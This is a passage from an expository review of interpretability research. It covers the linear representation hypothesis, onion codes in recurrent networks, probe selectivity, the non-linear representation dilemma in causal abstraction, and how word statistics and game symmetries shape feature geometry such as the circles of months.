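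Engels and colleagues accepted the distinction between features that are non-linear and features that merely have several dimensions. They added "One-Dimensionally" to their paper's title and, in a footnote, credited the discussion of the earlier version with drawing the distinction. The circles they found are evidence against only the claim that features are one-dimensional.

The onion breaks the rule about scaling, because a token's magnitude encodes its position in the list rather than how strongly it is present. Making b ten times larger moves it from the second position to the first. A sparse autoencoder might therefore describe the state for "a b c" as a strong "a" and a weak "b", even though the network holds both tokens equally firmly. For "a b b", it could combine both copies of b into one entry with strength 0.11.

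But the onion representation is still additive. In the ideal case, each token at each position has a fixed vector, such as 0.1b, and the state is exactly the sum of these vectors. This meets Garg and colleagues' definition of linear representation, but it lacks their other property, linear accessibility, because no linear probe can recover the separate parts of the sum. "Non-linear" therefore describes the readout better than it describes how the network combines the tokens.

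Lee and colleagues discuss a different version of the hypothesis, in which Park and colleagues ask three questions about a concept: whether all changes from one value to another share a subspace, whether a linear probe can measure it, and whether adding a vector can change it. In the onion, adding 0.1(d − b) always changes b to d in the second position, whatever the other tokens are, but no linear probe can identify the token there.

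*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains why a successful edit and a successful probe are different kinds of evidence. Suppose we stretch the first coordinate of every activation tenfold and adjust the next weights so that the network behaves exactly as before. An edit that used to add (1, 1) must now add (10, 1) to have the same effect, while a probe with weights (1, 1) now needs weights (0.1, 1) to give the same readings. Because the edit and the probe have to change in opposite ways, Yao and colleagues see the hypothesis as a family of claims that need separate tests.

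The onion representation would remain after the stretching, because the vectors for b at its three positions would still lie on one line, in the proportions 1 to 0.1 to 0.01. The representation therefore does not depend on the coordinates chosen to describe the state.

The table applies the main senses of "linear" to ideal versions of the two codes:

| Sense of "linear" | Weekday circle | Onion |
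|---|---|---|
| The variable has a single direction to itself | no | no |
| The variable has a small subspace to itself | yes | no |
| The activation is a sum of fixed vectors | yes | yes |
| A longer vector means greater intensity | roughly | no |
| A linear probe can read the value | yes | no |
| Adding a fixed vector changes one value to another | yes | yes |

### Does the onion refute the strong form?

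The distinction between a weak hypothesis (some features are directions) and a strong one (all of them are) comes from Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought the evidence supported the weak form well. But finding many features that are directions is weak evidence that everything else in a network is a direction too, especially when researchers mostly use methods that can only find directions.

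Smith also questioned whether all of a network's knowledge must be explicitly represented. A chess program needs some record of the board, but it may have no representation of the rule that knights move in an L-shape, only many circuits that together produce legal knight moves. Smith took this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It is a different objection from the one raised by the onion representation, which stores the list explicitly but in an unusual format.

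In the comments on the essay, Smith said that a structure that clearly serves some algorithmic purpose but doesn't fit the model of features as directions would count against the strong form. The onion in the small GRUs is such a structure, since the networks can't repeat the list without it, so the strong form is false if it is about all neural networks. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong".

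There are good reasons to doubt that the onion matters for large language models, which are what most people who use the hypothesis care about. The onion appeared only in small networks, and with 512 channels the same design learned separate subspaces. It also suits only tasks that need the items in order or in reverse order. To read the fifth token, a network must first remove the other four. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge both limits and say they don't know whether such codes are useful for more realistic tasks.

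They reply that a network's size should be judged relative to how much it has to store. A language model is far larger than their GRUs, but it also has to represent an enormous number of features in a fairly small residual stream, so it may face similar pressure to compress them. They suspect LSTMs would benefit from the same format and think it could arise in transformers and state-space models, but they tested none of these architectures.

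A transformer has less need for an onion representation in this task because it keeps a separate vector for every token in the list, and attention can retrieve any of them directly. It would need to pack the list into one vector only if a later step required the whole list in one place.

Even a small recurrent network can keep track of time by a vector's direction instead of its size. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes work by Sharma and colleagues on networks that must recall a feature after a fixed delay. Each step of the recurrence changes the feature's vector, so in a state with two channels, the feature's direction can depend on how long ago it appeared. The nonlinear networks could maintain five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two steps, and one with longer delays.

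### Looking for magnitude codes in larger models

No study published by early December 2026 seems to report an onion representation in a transformer or a state-space model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the impression that one does. It calls the strong hypothesis "almost certainly false" for transformers and cites Csordás and colleagues for onion-like codes in small language models as well as recurrent networks, but their study contains no language models.

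Several studies have also examined whether the length of an activation carries information. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) tested this for a range of concepts in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Linear probes worked almost as well after every activation was rescaled to length 1, while probes that received only the length did little better than chance.

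Length does matter for some purposes. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) either rotated the activations of Pythia language models or changed their length, moving them equally far each way. Small rotations damaged the prediction of ordinary text up to 43 times as much as changes in length. But changing the length did more harm when the models had to choose between sentences such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs". It lowered accuracy from 89.5 to 69.1 per cent, while comparable rotations lowered it only to 87.9 per cent. Models that rescale activations by a different method showed another pattern, so this may depend on the architecture. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) reports that in many language models, function words such as "the" differ from content words in a way that appears only when angle and length are considered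 together.

None of these experiments could have ruled out an onion representation, because they concern the length of the whole activation, while an onion depends on the relative sizes of its parts. Rescaling (0.99, 0.1) to length 1 leaves those proportions unchanged, so the list would remain. A linear probe would miss the smaller layers before and after rescaling. To look for an onion in a transformer, researchers would need to subtract a likely token from an activation and test whether another token becomes readable.

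State-space models are a more natural place to look, because they also have to carry earlier text forward in a recurrent state. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) tracked the word "Seattle" in Mamba-2, a state-space model, as it read a question that mentioned the Space Needle but not the city. At one layer, a readout of the recurrent state ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt, many words later. The state could still be an onion, because an onion's largest layer is always readable.

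*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) studies a task in which a model reads pairs of keys and values and must later return the value for a given key. The trained model's state looked meaningless at first, but projecting it onto the vocabulary produced approximately the full table of keys and values, with no need to remove any entries first. An onion representation would suit this task poorly, because the model can't know in advance which key it will have to look up.

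## What does it prove when a flexible readout succeeds?

The readout that recovered 98 per cent of the lists from the small recurrent networks was itself a recurrent network. Its flexibility hardly matters for a list of random tokens, because no decoder can recover tokens that the state doesn't contain. It matters much more for something like the board in Othello-GPT, which a strong enough probe could compute from the moves. Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if an encoding preserves its whole input, a probe with enough capacity and data can learn to compute anything about that input from it.

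### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to name the part of speech of each word. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They called this a control task, and the difference between the two scores the probe's selectivity:

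| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer gained 0.1 points on the real tags and more than 21 points on the random ones, so it mostly added capacity to memorize. In a second task, finding the word each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on random labels than on real ones.

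Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a baseline in 2026, but the method has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks give each word a fixed tag, which removes the ambiguity of real language, where "run" can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the activations and a probe can describe the labels, instead of tuning the probe's size for selectivity.

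*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that the same kinds of probe were substantially less accurate on random tags when they read an untrained network. This accuracy therefore can't depend only on the probe's memory, because then the network wouldn't matter. Training evidently makes words easier to recognise.

Nonlinear probes recovered the board far less accurately from an untrained Othello-GPT than from a trained one. This doesn't prove that the trained network computes the board, because training might only have made the list of moves easier for the probe to read.

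Random labels would help little as a control with Othello. Most test positions are new, so a probe that had memorised positions would fail on them. But the probe may have learned the rules, which also apply to new games. A better control would be to train the probe to predict the board that the same moves would produce under a different rule for flipping discs. If it did equally well on this game, which the network had never learned, the probe would probably be computing the board itself.

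The wave-based probe recognised numbers left out of its training, so it can't have memorised their vectors. But a probe that computes its answer can still pass a test on held-out cases. Limiting a probe's size restricts what it can compute, but sometimes very little computation is needed. For example, two hidden units are enough to work out a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is.

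### Why working edits did not settle the format

In Othello-GPT, edits through the nonlinear probe worked about as well as adding a single vector, although only adding the vector required knowing the format. An edit that turns a black disc white must change "mine" to "theirs" when Black is about to move, and "theirs" to "mine" when White is. Gradient descent runs separately on each activation, so it can find the right direction each time without showing researchers that there are two directions.

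When a probe fails, as some did on the onion networks, it shows only that this kind of probe, with these labels and this training, didn't find the variable. Researchers who restrict their probes to keep them from computing the answer themselves therefore risk missing unusual formats.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction was a promising solution because it tests a proposed variable by changing it and observing the effect. It treats an algorithm and a network each as a system of variables that affect one another. The two match if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding part of the network.

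Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The task is to look at two pairs of objects and decide whether both pairs match or both don't. One algorithm for this is

$$B_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \qquad B_2 = [A_3 = A_4], \qquad C = [B_1 = B_2],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise.

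In a small hand-built network for the task, two units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. Both are zero exactly when the first two inputs are equal, so together they correspond to $B_1$. Suppose the inputs are 1, 1, 0, 1. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is no. If we copy these two units' values from a run in which the first pair didn't match, the answer should change to yes.

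Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own neurons. An alignment map $\phi$ is a reversible function that rewrites an activation as a new list of coordinates, and the researcher assigns some of these coordinates to each variable in a hypothesized algorithm. The researcher copies a variable's coordinates from one run to another, then reverses $\phi$ to turn the result back into an activation. If $\phi$ is a rotation, this method is called distributed alignment search (DAS). The usual score is the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. The choice of map is also a problem for other methods, since Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) describe activation patching, sparse autoencoders and steering in the same causal terms.

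### Any network, any algorithm

Nothing in the definition requires the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, some map will perfectly match any network to any algorithm for its task. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all possible texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
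- At every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each variable its own place, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

They proved that the second assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers with random initial weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold for language models in practice.

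The proof builds a map that does nearly all the computation itself. The inputs are numbered, and the map rewrites each activation so that every coordinate alone identifies the input. With two coordinates, input 17 becomes (17, 17) and input 42 becomes (42, 42). If the first coordinate is assigned to $B_1$, swapping it from input 42 into input 17 gives (42, 17). No real input produces this pair, so the map can turn it back into any unused activation. The algorithm determines the correct answer when $B_1$ comes from input 42 and everything else comes from input 17. If that answer is yes, the map turns the pair into an activation that makes the network answer yes. There are always enough unused activations, because there are only countably many inputs but uncountably many activations.

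The network only needs to represent different inputs differently and be able to produce each answer. The map contains the rest of the algorithm, much as a powerful probe could contain the rules of Othello.

A map that exists may still be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as the nonlinear maps. They first tried the task with two pairs, on a network with three hidden layers. Rotations worked much less well at the third layer, which might suggest that the two comparisons were harder to reach there. With nonlinear maps, swaps worked almost perfectly at every layer. Even on an untrained network, the most complex map scored over 80 per cent.

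For another algorithm, which stores only a copy of the first object, every kind of map stayed near 50 per cent. The nonlinear map could fit 1,000 training examples but not 1.28 million, so it probably lacked the capacity to learn the solution guaranteed by the theorem.

The next experiment tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Of four model sizes, only the two largest learned the task. Nonlinear maps could match the algorithm to all four, and the match was perfect when the models were untrained, with random weights.

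For the largest model, an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly throughout training, even before the model began to solve the task after about 3,000 steps. The scores of linear maps rose roughly as the model's accuracy did. This makes the linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn that intuition into a formal argument.

These tests used new sentences, but the names in them could also appear in the training sentences. When the researchers trained and tested the maps on separate sets of names, even complex maps no longer worked on the random model, apparently because they had relied on memorised names. On the trained model, nonlinear maps still worked perfectly and linear ones fairly well. This is the most useful experiment in the study because it distinguishes a model that can do the task from one that can't, without restricting the map.

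The dilemma in the title is that linear maps may miss variables stored nonlinearly, while unrestricted maps can find variables that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a level of flexibility in between.

### Does a perfect match explain anything?

Geiger and Icard, who helped develop causal abstraction for neural networks, accept the theorem. With Harding, they compare it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who showed that on a loose enough definition almost any physical object runs any program. They are still inclined to say that the network implements the algorithm, because the map gives control over the network's answers. But they don't think every such claim explains much. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do with new inputs or after further training. For example, a child who uses the algorithm above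 to compare pairs of shapes and faces should also be able to compare pairs of arrows.

They give an example in which the match seems wrong. A circuit stores only the final answer and whether the first pair matches. These determine whether the second pair matches, since it does exactly when the two stored values are equal. A suitable map can therefore treat $B_2$ as a variable of this circuit, even though the circuit never stores it.

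In Othello-GPT, whether a disc is black follows from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A nonlinear map can therefore treat "black" as one of the network's variables, and swapping its value can work. "Mine" has the advantage of a simpler rule, with one vector for each square that works on both players' turns.

The two sides disagree less than the theorem suggests. Sutter and colleagues agree that generalisation should play a crucial role, and they tested it with new names. They and Geiger and colleagues disagree partly about what "implement" means. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear code in a pretrained large language model. If that is still true, restricting the maps to linear ones loses little in practice.

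Even with their answer, researchers still have to decide how new the test cases must be. The random Pythia models passed a test with new sentences but failed one with new names, and the theory gives no way to predict which difference will matter. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition to locate variables in language models, also warns that a nonlinear version of DAS may find features that the model doesn't contain, and calls for additional validation.

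### Linear maps can also invent features

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't remove the problem. *Perturbation* (2026) describes linear DAS as both too expressive and not expressive enough, because it finds structure in untrained models and misses nonlinear structure in trained ones. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed how a linear map can invent a feature in a trained model. They tried to make Pythia-1B choose "is" after a masculine subject and "are" after a feminine one, a rule that doesn't exist in English and that the model doesn't follow.

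To see how a swap can work anyway, suppose that an activation holds the subject's gender as $g$ (−1 for masculine, 1 for feminine) and its number as $n$ (−1 for singular, 1 for plural), and that the verb depends only on $n$. Use the linear map

$$\phi(g, n) = (u, w) = (2g + n,\ g).$$

1. "The man" is (−1, −1), so $u = -3$ and $w = -1$.
2. "The woman" is (1, −1), so $u = 1$ and $w = 1$.
3. Copying $u$ from the second into the first gives $u = 1$ and $w = -1$.
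4. Reversing the map gives $g = w = -1$ and $n = u - 2w = 3$.

The subject is still masculine, but its value along the number direction has moved from −1 to 3, so the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is", even though both original sentences were singular. The map turned a difference in gender into a change in number.

A rotation has less freedom, so in this example copying one rotated coordinate could move $n$ from −1 to at most 0, halfway between singular and plural. In the real experiment, rotations had some effect but were much less reliable than maps that added a free linear step on just two coordinates. Sutter and colleagues proved that rotations can also produce such features, under stricter conditions.

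The second case is more worrying because the proposed variable was plausible. In 27 + 64, the units add up to more than 9, so an algorithm would carry a one to the tens. Swapping in "no carry" from another sum should change the answer from 91 to 81. Such swaps worked well in Llama-3.1-8B with the slightly freer maps. But removing the two dimensions that the map had found lowered accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1. The model can add almost as well without those two dimensions, but it may still use them when they are present and compute the carry another way when they are removed.

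A plot of the outputs gave another reason for doubt. For subject number, a genuine feature, ordinary singular prompts lay in the region of the plane that produces singular verbs, and plural prompts lay in the region that produces plural verbs. In the two doubtful cases, the groups of prompts were separated along one direction, but the output changed along a perpendicular one. The model's ordinary activations never crossed the boundary that the edits used.

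According to Sutter and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues showed a similar effect in 2024, in which a swap can combine a direction that later layers ignore with a normally dormant one that affects the output. Wu and colleagues replied that using an ignored direction doesn't make an edit wrong, because part of a real feature may lie along it. That defence doesn't easily apply to gender and verb number, which are separate features that there is no reason for the model to combine.

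### Reading directions and storing directions

The map in the example reads the activation with the vector (2, 1) but writes its change along (0, 1). Real features can also have different directions for reading and storing. Suppose the network stores feature $i$ along $a_i$, and a linear probe reads it with weights $b_i$. As with a neuron, the probe reads the feature correctly when $b_i^\top a_i$ is 1 and the dot products of $b_i$ with the other features' storage directions are close to zero. These conditions can hold even if $b_i$ and $a_i$ point in different directions.

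Suppose a network stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). A probe with weights (1, −1) reads "cat" perfectly, because the contribution from "happy" cancels, and a probe with weights (0, 1) reads "happy". If a researcher adds the storing vector (1, 0) to an activation, only the reading for "cat" rises. If the researcher adds the "cat" probe's weights instead, the reading for "cat" rises by 2 and the reading for "happy" falls by 1.

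Garg and colleagues proved that the gap can be almost as large as possible. They start with nearly orthogonal vectors $c_i$ of length 1 and add a shared vector to each set:

$$a_i = c_i + \lambda a^*, \qquad b_i = c_i + \lambda b^*.$$

With $\lambda = 3$, a feature's storing and reading directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, while the storing directions of different features have a similarity of about 0.9. Linear probes can still read every feature accurately, but adding one probe's weights to the activation would raise the reading for its own feature by about 10 and for every other feature by about 9.

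This is a mathematical construction, and Garg and colleagues didn't measure whether real networks do anything similar. It also needs long vectors, because if all the storing and reading vectors have lengths close to 1, the two directions for each feature must nearly coincide. In Othello-GPT the gap between the two directions can't be very harmful, since vectors taken from linear probes worked well as edits. Sparse autoencoders also have separate weights for reading and storing a feature, and Garg and colleagues note that this has caused confusion about which is the feature's "true" direction. In their framework both directions are real, but only the storing vector describes what the feature adds to the activation.

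### What a claim about a format has to show

Someone who claims to know a format should be able to predict the result of an edit that would turn out differently under a rival format, since a successful edit adds little evidence if it would have turned out the same under every rival. Copying the model's representations from calendar questions into plain sums was a good test, because totals of 3 and 15 would have given the same result if the model had held only a position on the circle of months.

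The edit should also leave little chance that the answer comes from the map rather than the network. A fixed vector carries less of this risk than gradient descent through a probe, and testing on new names carries less than testing on new sentences. The format should describe both the network's ordinary activations and the edited ones, and removing the supposed code should hurt performance on the task unless the network has another copy.

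The vectors for "mine" and "theirs" meet most of these criteria. The evidence that Llama 3 8B represents each decimal digit on its own circle is weaker. Most of the edits missed their exact target, and a probe could also read the tens digit from a wave that repeats every 100 numbers.

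## Why do networks settle on these formats?

Training rewards a network for correct predictions, and many formats could support the same predictions, so something else must narrow the choice. For the calendar circles, the best candidate is the text the models learn from.

### Circles from counting words

The word "January" appears near "February" more often than near "August". Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that facts like this are enough to arrange a model's representations of the months in a circle. Their main assumption is that how often two months occur together, compared with chance, depends only on the interval between them. January and March are then related in the same way as August and October. This is a translation symmetry, because moving both months along the calendar by the same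 number of steps leaves their relation unchanged.

Their theorem is about word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of language model that gives each word one fixed vector and learns only from which words occur near each other. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ close together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ their separate frequencies. The model effectively learns from a table with the entries

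$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

An entry in the table is zero if the two words occur together as often as chance would suggest, and positive if they occur together more often. Training brings the dot product of two words' vectors as close as possible to their entry. The principal components of the vectors therefore come from the table's eigenvectors, which are the patterns that multiplying by the table only scales, each by a number called its eigenvalue.

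Four seasons are enough to see how this produces a circle. Here is a table with made-up numbers:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Summer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Autumn | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Winter | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row is the row above, moved one place to the right. Multiplying the table by the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (0.9, 0, −0.9, 0), which is the same pattern times 0.9. Multiplying it by (0, 1, 0, −1) also scales that pattern by 0.9. If we use the first pattern for the horizontal coordinates and the second for the vertical ones, spring is at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). The seasons lie on a circle in the right order, although the table does not explicitly include a circle.

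The other two eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). The first is the same for every season, so PCA removes it when it subtracts the average. The second has the eigenvalue 0.3 and adds a smaller third coordinate, which raises spring and autumn and lowers summer and winter, bending the circle into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues found this shape in the vectors for months and called the plots "Calendar Pringles", after the crisps.

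For the circle to have a larger eigenvalue than the third coordinate, the entries must be symmetric and neighbouring seasons must also occur together more often than opposite ones. If the entries are $a$ for a season with itself, $b$ for neighbouring seasons and $c$ for opposite ones, the circle has the eigenvalue $a - c$ and the third coordinate has $a - 2b + c$, so the circle's is larger only if $b$ is larger than $c$. If $b$ and $c$ are equal, all four seasons are equally far apart and have no order.

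The same argument works for a 12 by 12 table of months. Let $c(d)$ be the entry for two months that are $d$ steps apart, and give month $j$ the value $\cos(30^\circ j)$. Multiplying row $i$ of the table by these values gives

$$\sum_d c(d)\cos\big(30^\circ(i+d)\big) = \cos(30^\circ i)\,\sum_d c(d)\cos(30^\circ d).$$

The sine terms cancel because the matrix entry is the same for a step forward and a step back. The cosine wave is therefore an eigenvector, and the matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue. Together they put the months on a circle, 30 degrees apart. Waves that complete two or more cycles a year are also eigenvectors, but they have smaller eigenvalues if the entries fall off roughly exponentially with the interval between months, as they do in real text.

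### How well the theorem fits real models

Karkada and colleagues measured the table on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. The entries for months came close to the assumed symmetry, except for "May", which is also a verb. They left "May" out when they computed the principal components of the word vectors.

The theorem also assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce the table exactly and that no eigenvalue is negative. Wikipedia's table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Karkada and colleagues say this is why their predictions usually get the overall size of the waves wrong, although the relative sizes are right.

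Years don't repeat, so the theory predicts an open curve with ripples for them instead of a loop. The vectors for the years from 1700 to 2020 follow such a curve, except for kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that the war years don't relate to neighbouring years the way other years do.

The theorem doesn't cover transformers, so the evidence for large models comes from comparing the shapes of their activations with the predicted shapes. Activations of Google's Gemma 2 2B form the predicted loop for months and the predicted curve for years. For US states, the main components vary slowly across the map, as the theory predicts. Unlike a fixed word vector, the model's activation for "May" also depends on context. When the input is only the word "May", the activation stays out of place through all the layers, but in "The month of the year is May" it moves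 towards its place on the loop.

A matching shape is weaker evidence than an experiment in which changing the training text changes the format. Fu and colleagues came closest to such an experiment when they swapped number sequences between texts. The last digit became much harder to read from the transformer, so the words around a number do affect how a model stores it. The symmetry argument might extend to the waves in number representations. For example, if numbers ten apart occurred together unusually often, a wave with period 10 would have a large eigenvalue. Karkada and colleagues tested months, dates, years and states, but not numbers or weekdays.

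### Erasing the pairs of months

In the most surprising experiment, Karkada and colleagues removed the entries that seem to create the circle. They set every entry for a pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. This has much the same effect as deleting every sentence that mentions two months. They then computed new 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors came close to the original values of the erased entries.

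The months' circular order came from the other words they occur with. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more often with "August". A co-occurrence table of just the twelve months and ten seasonal words was enough to recover the circle. When the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the months had no clear order.

The researchers explain this with a model in which each seasonal word is tied most strongly to its own time of year. The eigenvalues for the yearly waves grow with the number of such words, while the erased block always has 144 entries, so erasing it hardly changes the main eigenvectors when the vocabulary is large. The circle therefore depends less on sentences that mention several months than on the time of year's effect on a large part of the vocabulary.

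This experiment changed a table of counts. It shows that the circle in word embeddings is robust, but the researchers didn't train a large language model on text without pairs of months.

### Why the circle bends

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) start from the concept instead of word counts. They treat a feature as a set of values with distances between them, such as the dates of the year. They assume that each value has its own direction in activation space and that the direction changes continuously with the value. The representation therefore has the same basic shape as the concept. A cycle becomes a loop, a timeline becomes an open curve, and seven separate values become seven separate points.

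If we also assume that the cosine similarity of two nearby directions depends only on how far apart the values are, then lengths along the curve are proportional to distances between the values.

Modell and colleagues also suggest, as a working hypothesis, that the curve bends into more dimensions than it seems to need because bending lets the next layer read more from it with a single matrix. The saddle of seasons is a simple example. On the flat circle, no linear readout can separate spring and autumn from summer and winter, for the same reason that no linear probe could separate black from white in Othello-GPT. The saddle's third coordinate separates them. But the word counts produce the same bend regardless of what later layers need, so we can't tell from the bend which explanation is right.

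Their test on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 gave mixed results. The years lay along the curve in almost perfect order, but recent years were too far apart. The distances fitted well (a correlation of 0.99) only after the researchers replaced each year by $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, 1998 and 1999 are almost six times as far apart as 1900 and 1901. Translation symmetry would make these two gaps equal, so the result conflicts with it. The symmetry may therefore hold less well for years in GPT-2 than for months in Wikipedia.

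### Features that help each other

Superposition is another possible explanation for the circle of months. When features tend to occur together, a signal from one to another can be useful. The standard account of superposition, in which a network arranges feature directions to keep false signals small, does not explain why January lies next to February. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) points out that this account assumes unrelated features.

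To test this, they reduced passages of Wikipedia to lists of which of 10,000 common words each one contains, ignoring word order. A small network had to compress each list $f$ into far fewer numbers and rebuild it. If word $i$ has the vector $w_i$, its rebuilt value is

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (w_i^\top w_j)\,f_j + b_i\Big).$$

The network rebuilds each word from a sum that also contains the signals from all the other words in the passage. Because "December" often occurs with "Christmas", a positive dot product between their vectors helps to rebuild "Christmas". If a passage names all twelve months, their signals to "Christmas" nearly cancel, because the months' vectors are spread around a circle.

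Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, also favours sharing directions, because sharing needs smaller weights. If each of $d$ features has its own vector of length 1, the squared lengths add up to $d$. If the network keeps only the $m$ main directions in the data, the sum is $m$. For example, if twelve features always rise and fall together in a yearly wave, two dimensions are enough, and each feature's vector has a squared length of only 1/6. Each feature then supplies a sixth of its own rebuilt value, and the other eleven supply the rest.

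The format also depends on how many dimensions the network has. In a test with twelve artificial features arranged in a cycle, networks with fewer than six dimensions represented the features in a circle. With six to ten dimensions, they placed the features in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove false signals. With twelve, they gave each feature its own direction.

On real text, a network with 1,000 dimensions arranged the months in a circle, as did PCA on the word lists alone. As the number of dimensions increased, the months became orthogonal and the circle disappeared, while the first ten Roman numerals kept their order for longer. Clusters of related words, such as names or sports, were clear with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but returned when the researchers added weight decay.

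Both studies trace the circle to the same statistics, but extra dimensions make it more exact in the theorem on word embeddings and eventually destroy it in the compression network. The effects differ because word embeddings have to reproduce how often words occur together, while the compression network has to recover exactly which words are present. A language model has to do some of both, so it is unclear whether a much larger model would still have the circle.

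### A circle can come from the data or from the task

Word statistics can't explain every circle. The training data for the small networks that learned modular addition contained each pair of numbers only once, so no two numbers occurred together more often than others. These networks formed circles because their calculation required sines and cosines.

Prieto and colleagues found a similar case when they trained a network to give the direction from one US city to another, again with each pair appearing only once. A linear probe could read the coordinates of cities the probe had not trained on, with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Keeping only the dimensions for the coordinates lowered the network's accuracy from 98 to 93 per cent, while removing those dimensions lowered it to 22 per cent.

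A plot can look the same in both cases, so Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the items occur together in the data in the pattern the plot shows. Months do, so a language model would probably arrange them in a circle even if it never calculated with them. This fits GPT-2, which has the circles but can't do calendar arithmetic, and Llama-3.1-8B, which adds months as decimal numbers. A circle is therefore no evidence that a model computes with angles. The statistics determine only where the existing words go, and give no reason to expect a meaning halfway between two of them.

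All of these accounts were proposed after the calendar circles were discovered. But the theory of Karkada and colleagues needs only word counts as input, so researchers could use it to predict the shape of other concepts before examining a model. Karkada and colleagues derived two new predictions from it, and both held in word embeddings. The first is that plotting any two components of the vectors for years against each other should give a Lissajous curve, the looping figure that two waves of different frequency trace out. The second is that a linear probe for the year should improve at a particular rate as it receives more components.

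### One set of rules for both players

The rules of Othello explain the "mine" and "theirs" format. After Black opens with C4, Black has discs on C4, D4, E4 and D5, and White has one on E5. White can play C3, C5 or E3. If we swap the colour of every disc and let Black move, the legal moves are again C3, C5 and E3. Nanda points out that this works for any position because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players. With the labels "mine" and "theirs", the two positions are identical, so what the network learns about one applies to the other.

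This saves neurons. Suppose that $e$, $t$ and $m$ are 1 if C1 is empty, D2 is theirs and E3 is mine, and 0 otherwise. A single neuron that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(e + t + m - 2)$$

is active only if all three are true, which makes C1 a legal move. With black and white, the network would need one such neuron for Black's turns and another for White's, and each would also have to check whose turn it is. Relabelling the discs costs little, because a transformer computes the board anew at every move anyway.

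The symmetry explains which variable the network stores, but not why the network stores it as a direction. Nanda and colleagues suggest only that matrix multiplication lets each neuron easily pick out the linear features it needs, and they leave a full explanation to future work.

Anyone who knew the rules could have predicted these labels, but there is no sign that anyone did. Nanda and colleagues call the labels sensible "in hindsight". Chris Olah correctly predicted an underlying linear code, but not that it would use "mine" and "theirs". The account has gained support since then. Chawla and colleagues later changed how discs flip but kept the rules the same for both players, and linear probes for "mine" and "yours" worked in every variant.

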